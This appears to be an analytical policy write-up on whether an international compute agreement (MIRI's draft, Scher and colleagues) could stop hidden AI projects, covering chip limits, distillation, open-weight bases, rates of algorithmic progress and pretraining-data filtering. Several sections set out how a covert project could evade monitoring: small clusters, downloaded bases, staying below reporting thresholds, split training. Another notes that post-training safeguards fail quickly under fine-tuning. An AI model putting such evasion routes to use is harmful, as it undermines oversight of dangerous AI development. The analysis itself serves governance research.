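Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP wouldn't affect any of these models, and none of the bases alone would reach his reporting threshold of 10^25. But he also counts the compute used to prepare data and, for a distilled model, to train the teacher. This brings the total for DeepSeek's Llama 70B student to about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP with the earlier estimate for R1's base, or 1.03 × 10^25 with MIRI's figure for R1. The second total is above the threshold, so the developer might have to report the student even though fine-tuning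 it took only a few thousand chip-hours. MIRI's draft defines a training run as only the process that adjusts a model's parameters, so text written by a teacher adds nothing to the student's total.

### Whether 16 chips is too low a limit

In an online discussion of MIRI's draft, one critic argued that the limit could safely be higher. The largest known training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years at half their 16-bit speed. Because those runs hadn't caused a catastrophe, the critic saw no need to keep unmonitored projects so far behind. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed by a factor of ten, and the aim was to keep such a project about 50 years from the frontier, the limit could be about 64 chips.

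MIRI replied that most of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. Its agreement is meant to keep projects below 10^24 FLOP, 1/500 of the critic's figure. It also recommended assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which would reduce the critic's answer to about 32 chips.

The critic and MIRI agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what counts as dangerous. The critic treats the largest existing models as proof that their level of compute is safe. MIRI thinks those models may already be close to dangerous abilities, because AI companies have said they can't rule out that their systems would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It also thinks current tests can't reliably show how capable a model is. If MIRI is right about the tests, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that an agreement could safely let everyone use that much compute.

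Raising the limit from 16 chips to 64 would matter most for base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At MIRI's speed, pretraining Qwen2.5-Math-7B would take 146 days instead of 585, and Llama 3.1 8B would take about 130 instead of 526. A run would reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP in six months instead of two years. Lowering the limit to eight chips would have less effect on the smallest useful base models. With eight chips, pretraining an 8B model on a trillion tokens would take 70 days, and pretraining MobileLLM-R1-950M would take 35.

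Lowering the limit from 16 H100s would also make it harder to enforce, and MIRI already concedes that a cluster of that size "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Satellite images and power records help to locate large data centres, but an H100 uses only about as much power as an average American home, so countries would depend mainly on mandatory reporting, sales records and informants to find the smallest covered clusters. Developers may also divide training among several sites, and the draft would restrict research on distributed training.

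The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but its appendix allows two years for those with 16 to 100 chips. The appendix's deadlines roughly match the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 chips could do so in 12 days and should be registered by day 10, while one of 100 chips would need 117 days and should be registered by day 100.

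This schedule would enforce the ban better than the duty to report, since 100 chips could pass the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in little more than a day. MIRI also hopes that someone might notice an illegal run because of its length, since keeping 16 chips on one training run for 730 days would be unprecedented. A base model that takes 35 days to pretrain would give inspectors and whistleblowers much less time to detect it.

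## Whether pretraining would become the bottleneck for a hidden project

With 16 H100s, a hidden project could distil R1 into a 32-billion-parameter student in less than a week. Pretraining the student's base model on the same hardware would take seven years or more. This suggests that distillation only moves the bottleneck to pretraining, because a project still needs a base model to add reasoning to. If so, governments could control reasoning models by limiting pretraining, while paying little attention to fine-tuning.

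Pretraining would not be the bottleneck for a hidden project that wants something like DeepSeek's distilled models, because the project can download the base models. Falling compute requirements would make pretraining even less of an obstacle within a few years. Pretraining is more likely to be the bottleneck for abilities that depend on specialised knowledge or that no published model supports.

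### The bases a project could download

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table gives some of the scores.

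| Model | Released | Weights | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, updated version | July 2025 | open | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | open | no estimate | 151.6 |
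| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | closed | no estimate | 158.2 |

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, when the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, whose versions of the open models may perform worse than the originals.

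Even if open models lag further behind closed ones, those already released are strong. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step computer tasks that customers pay closed-model companies for. In another Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on versions that had not yet received them, at about $1,000 each. A hidden project could get that ability from the released model without pretraining or distilling anything in secret.

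A project with 16 H100s could also run a large reasoning model without distilling it. The chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, according to Scher and colleagues, and DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Distilling into a smaller student could then reduce running costs or produce a more specialised model.

### Why an agreement would leave them in use

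At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 32B base model take up 64 gigabytes. They fit on a cheap portable drive, and every copy works as well as the original. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that there is no way to withdraw all copies of a model once the public can download it.

MIRI's draft agreement accepts this and exempts existing models from its ban. Its ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on training them further is generous for a small model. With 8 billion parameters, it covers

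10^23 / (6 × 8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^12 tokens

or about 200 times what DeepSeek's students processed. Below the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train the same model on 200 billion tokens without telling anyone. Runwal and colleagues needed only 27 billion to repair several weak bases.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and only the one by Scher and colleagues sets a fixed ceiling on post-training. A hidden project would ignore that ceiling anyway.

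The exemption therefore relies on existing models being safe even after further training. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that point, they write, governments would have to control the use of chips for running models as well as training them, which would be much more intrusive.

### When the stock would age

The downloadable bases would fall further behind if companies kept training better models but stopped publishing the weights. A lag of four months would grow to sixteen after a year. The existing bases would work as well as before, but a project that wanted to match the newest closed models would have a growing gap to close.

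Under a full halt, with nobody able to train above 10^24 FLOP, the closed models would stop improving too, so the stock would stay about as close to them as it was when the agreement began. The models in the stock would lack knowledge of recent events, but this matters little for mathematics or programming.

Published base models would also be inadequate for a project that needed an ability none of them supports, even with good traces and plenty of fine-tuning. Nobody knows which abilities those are, and pretraining compute is a poor guide, since Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Still, MIRI mainly worries about superintelligence, and a project aiming for that would presumably want a better base model than any it could download.

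### How fast the required compute is falling

If a hidden project had to pretrain its own base model, the compute required would fall each year as methods and data improved. Estimates of this yearly reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold, partly because they measure different things.

The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They estimated how much less compute a model needs each year to predict text equally well. They start with the formula that predicts loss from parameters N and tokens D, and replace both with "effective" amounts that grow over time:

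N_eff = N e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the current year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are growth rates fitted to past models. A developer who waits a year can reach the same loss with e^a times fewer parameters and e^b times fewer tokens. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so it falls by a factor of e^(a+b). A threefold yearly saving therefore means a + b is about 1.1. The estimate covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023.

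*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two estimates close to this one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated about threefold from the prices of open models.

A later paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts results from many benchmarks on a single capability scale, so its estimate of compute savings includes some of the gain from post-training. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper's main method gives a sixfold saving per year, with a range of 2 to 50 across model families. Its two other methods give tenfold and twentyfold savings.

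The highest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how quickly the training compute needed to match a given benchmark score falls after a model first reaches it. For each score, the paper fits a line to the models that set a new record for low training compute between 2023 and 2025. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

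Those lines range from twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic took this spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic added that newer models may have been trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more of their computation when they answer, which training compute leaves out. Still, the critic's forecast for the following year was not far from the post's. It implied a roughly 13-fold saving on one test case, while the post's overall guess was 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

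The next table applies the four rates to Llama 3.1 8B, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to pretrain. The starting point is 526 days, the time 16 H100s would need at MIRI's optimistic speed.

| Yearly saving | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, 175 days | 8.0 × 10^22, 58 days | 3.0 × 10^21, 2 days |
| 6-fold | 1.2 × 10^23, 88 days | 2.0 × 10^22, 15 days | 9.3 × 10^19, under 2 hours |
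| 16-fold | 4.5 × 10^22, 33 days | 2.8 × 10^21, 2 days | 6.9 × 10^17, 43 seconds |
| 60-fold | 1.2 × 10^22, 9 days | 2.0 × 10^20, 4 hours | 9.3 × 10^14, under a tenth of a second |

The last entry, 9.3 × 10^14 FLOP, is absurdly low. It would train an 8-billion-parameter model on only about 19,000 tokens, the length of a long short story, which is far too little to teach it mathematics and English. A smaller model could train on more tokens with the same compute, but it would have less room to store what it learned. The fastest rates may describe two unusual years well, but they can't continue for five years.

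Part of the measured catch-up comes from distillation and synthetic text, where a small model learns from a larger one whose training compute nobody counts. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability for 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. A hidden project that distils its student would already have used some of this saving. If it has a strong open model to learn from, it could start from that model's weights and skip pretraining.

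The gains may also be smaller for small runs. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If other improvements behave like this, a large part of the measured progress comes from companies making their runs bigger, which a project with 16 chips can't do. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23.

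Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress is tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and it suspects that much of the progress comes from better data. A rate of threefold to sixfold seems more plausible than 60-fold for a base model to distil into, since the rate should exclude gains from distillation. Even threefold a year is fast enough to undermine a limit on clusters. After two years at that rate, 16 chips would be able to train a base model like Llama 3.1 8B within two months.

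Published base models such as Llama 3.1 8B don't show how little pretraining would be enough, although their long training runs make it seem that a lot is needed. Epoch AI found that training tokens per active parameter in open models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

### How far research limits could slow this

MIRI's proposed ban on research is meant to slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks to a third of its size each year. A limit of sixteen chips would fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible.

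The ban would also cover new ways of selecting and generating data. Inspectors would allow approved runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on a permitted list. Countries would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research.

Progress in reducing pretraining compute could be much slower for a hidden project. Most of the savings so far came from companies with enormous clusters that tried thousands of ideas and published many of them. A hidden team with 16 chips would have to find its own improvements and test them on small models, and methods that work on small models often fail on large ones.

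But a ban on new research can't remove what people already know. NVIDIA published its results on adding reasoning data early in pretraining, and Meta and Pleias described how they built small models with relatively little compute. A hidden project could apply all of this as soon as an agreement began, so the compute it needed would probably keep falling for a while as it caught up with existing knowledge. A single discovery could also make up for years of slow progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the required compute 7.2-fold, about as much as almost two years of ordinary progress would.

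MIRI concedes that its thresholds are a bet that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available before an agreement, and that secret research afterwards won't make 10^22 FLOP enough.

### Knowledge that reasoning traces don't supply

Most of the evidence that base models can work with little pretraining compute comes from mathematics, where a student model needs few facts and can check its own work. Some dangerous uses of AI might depend much more on specialised knowledge. MobileLLM-R1 and NVIDIA's 8B model both did far better in mathematics than on tests of general or scientific knowledge, so a base model pretrained with little compute may be useless for other purposes even if it looks good enough on AIME.

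Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate knowledge from reasoning in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They fine-tuned the instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on nearly a million of R1's traces, about half on mathematics and half on science and technology. They then had R1 list the general facts it had used on each test question, without the answer or any details of the question, and put those facts in the prompt. LabBench, in the last column, tests practical knowledge of biology research.

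| Model | GPQA | LabBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on traces | 40.8 | 33.8 |
| Qwen, original with R1's facts | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned with R1's facts | 54.5 | 43.9 |
| Llama, original | 28.1 | 33.6 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on traces | 39.4 | 36.6 |
| Llama, original with R1's facts | 43.6 | 42.3 |
| Llama, fine-tuned with R1's facts | 54.7 | 48.7 |

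Supplying the facts helped both models more than fine-tuning did. On LabBench, fine-tuning raised Qwen's score by barely one point, while supplying the facts raised it by nine. Giving the original models facts from their own answers made little difference, so the benefit came from R1's knowledge rather than the format.

Li and colleagues call the result an upper bound. R1 chose facts relevant to each question, and knowing which facts matter is part of answering it. A model may also have learned a fact in pretraining and failed to recall it.

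Recall seems to be part of the problem. Li and colleagues took the facts that appeared in the answers of students trained only on mathematics traces, and tested the original models on them. The original Qwen answered about 72 percent correctly and its student 73 percent, so training had added almost no new knowledge. Yet putting the student's facts in the original model's prompt raised its score on a broad knowledge test from 59.0 to 63.7. Fine-tuning had evidently made the student better at recalling useful facts already stored in the original model.

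This supports the view that training on reasoning traces brings out what a model learned in pretraining, at least for knowledge. A project could distil good reasoning habits into a base with little pretraining, but the student would still lack any facts its base hadn't learned. The project would have to supply those facts through further training or when the model is used.

### Bases that never read the hazardous text

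Developers could use this dependence on pretraining as a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, which took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on data from which they had filtered out documents related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on the stricter of two tests of hazardous knowledge.

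The gap was still substantially resistant to fine-tuning after the researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

Those 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the pretraining text. DeepSeek's fine-tuning was a similar fraction of its base models' pretraining and produced students that could solve competition problems. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek's students processed around 30 times as many tokens in total. Still, it suggests that a model takes longer to acquire a body of knowledge it lacks than to learn to reason with knowledge it has.

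A filtered model can still use hazardous information from a prompt or a search tool, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same tool could read the information directly. None of the defences they tested withstood every attack. The models were also small and fairly weak, and the tests were multiple-choice questions about related science, which measure knowledge and not whether a model could help anyone do harm. The researchers also did not measure how much more training would close the gap.

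Filtering also doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues report that several leading developers say they filter their pretraining data but give no precise details. If future open models reason much better than today's but lack the filtered knowledge, a project that wanted both would have to add the knowledge by training a filtered base model much further or by pretraining a new one. Pretraining would then be a more serious obstacle than it is now.

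### When pretraining would hold a project up

Pretraining would be the bottleneck for a project that needed an ability which no downloadable base supports and which further training could not add. How long it stayed the bottleneck would depend on the size of the hidden cluster and the rate of progress. If a base needs C FLOP with today's methods, the cluster can do C_max in a year, and the requirement falls by a factor of r annually, then the base comes within a year's work after

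t = log(C / C_max) / log r

years. For a base that would now take 10^26 FLOP, which is more than the estimate for GPT-5, the formula gives the following waits. The first rate is a hypothetical one for a world where research limits work well.

| Yearly saving | Wait with 16 H100s | Wait with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 13 years | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | 4.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 6-fold | 3.0 years | 8 months |
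| 16-fold | 1.9 years | 5 months |

A limit on pretraining could delay a hidden project by over a decade if progress were slow and the project had only 16 chips. If progress continued at threefold a year, the delay would be less than five years. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would reduce it to about one year, so the limit's effectiveness also depends on inspectors finding clusters of that size, and Scher and colleagues are not sure inspectors could.

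None of this applies to a project for which an existing base model is good enough. A limit on pretraining adopted now would leave that project's compute needs unchanged. To hold it back, a government would have to restrict fine-tuning or running models on clusters that MIRI already doubts anyone can reliably monitor.
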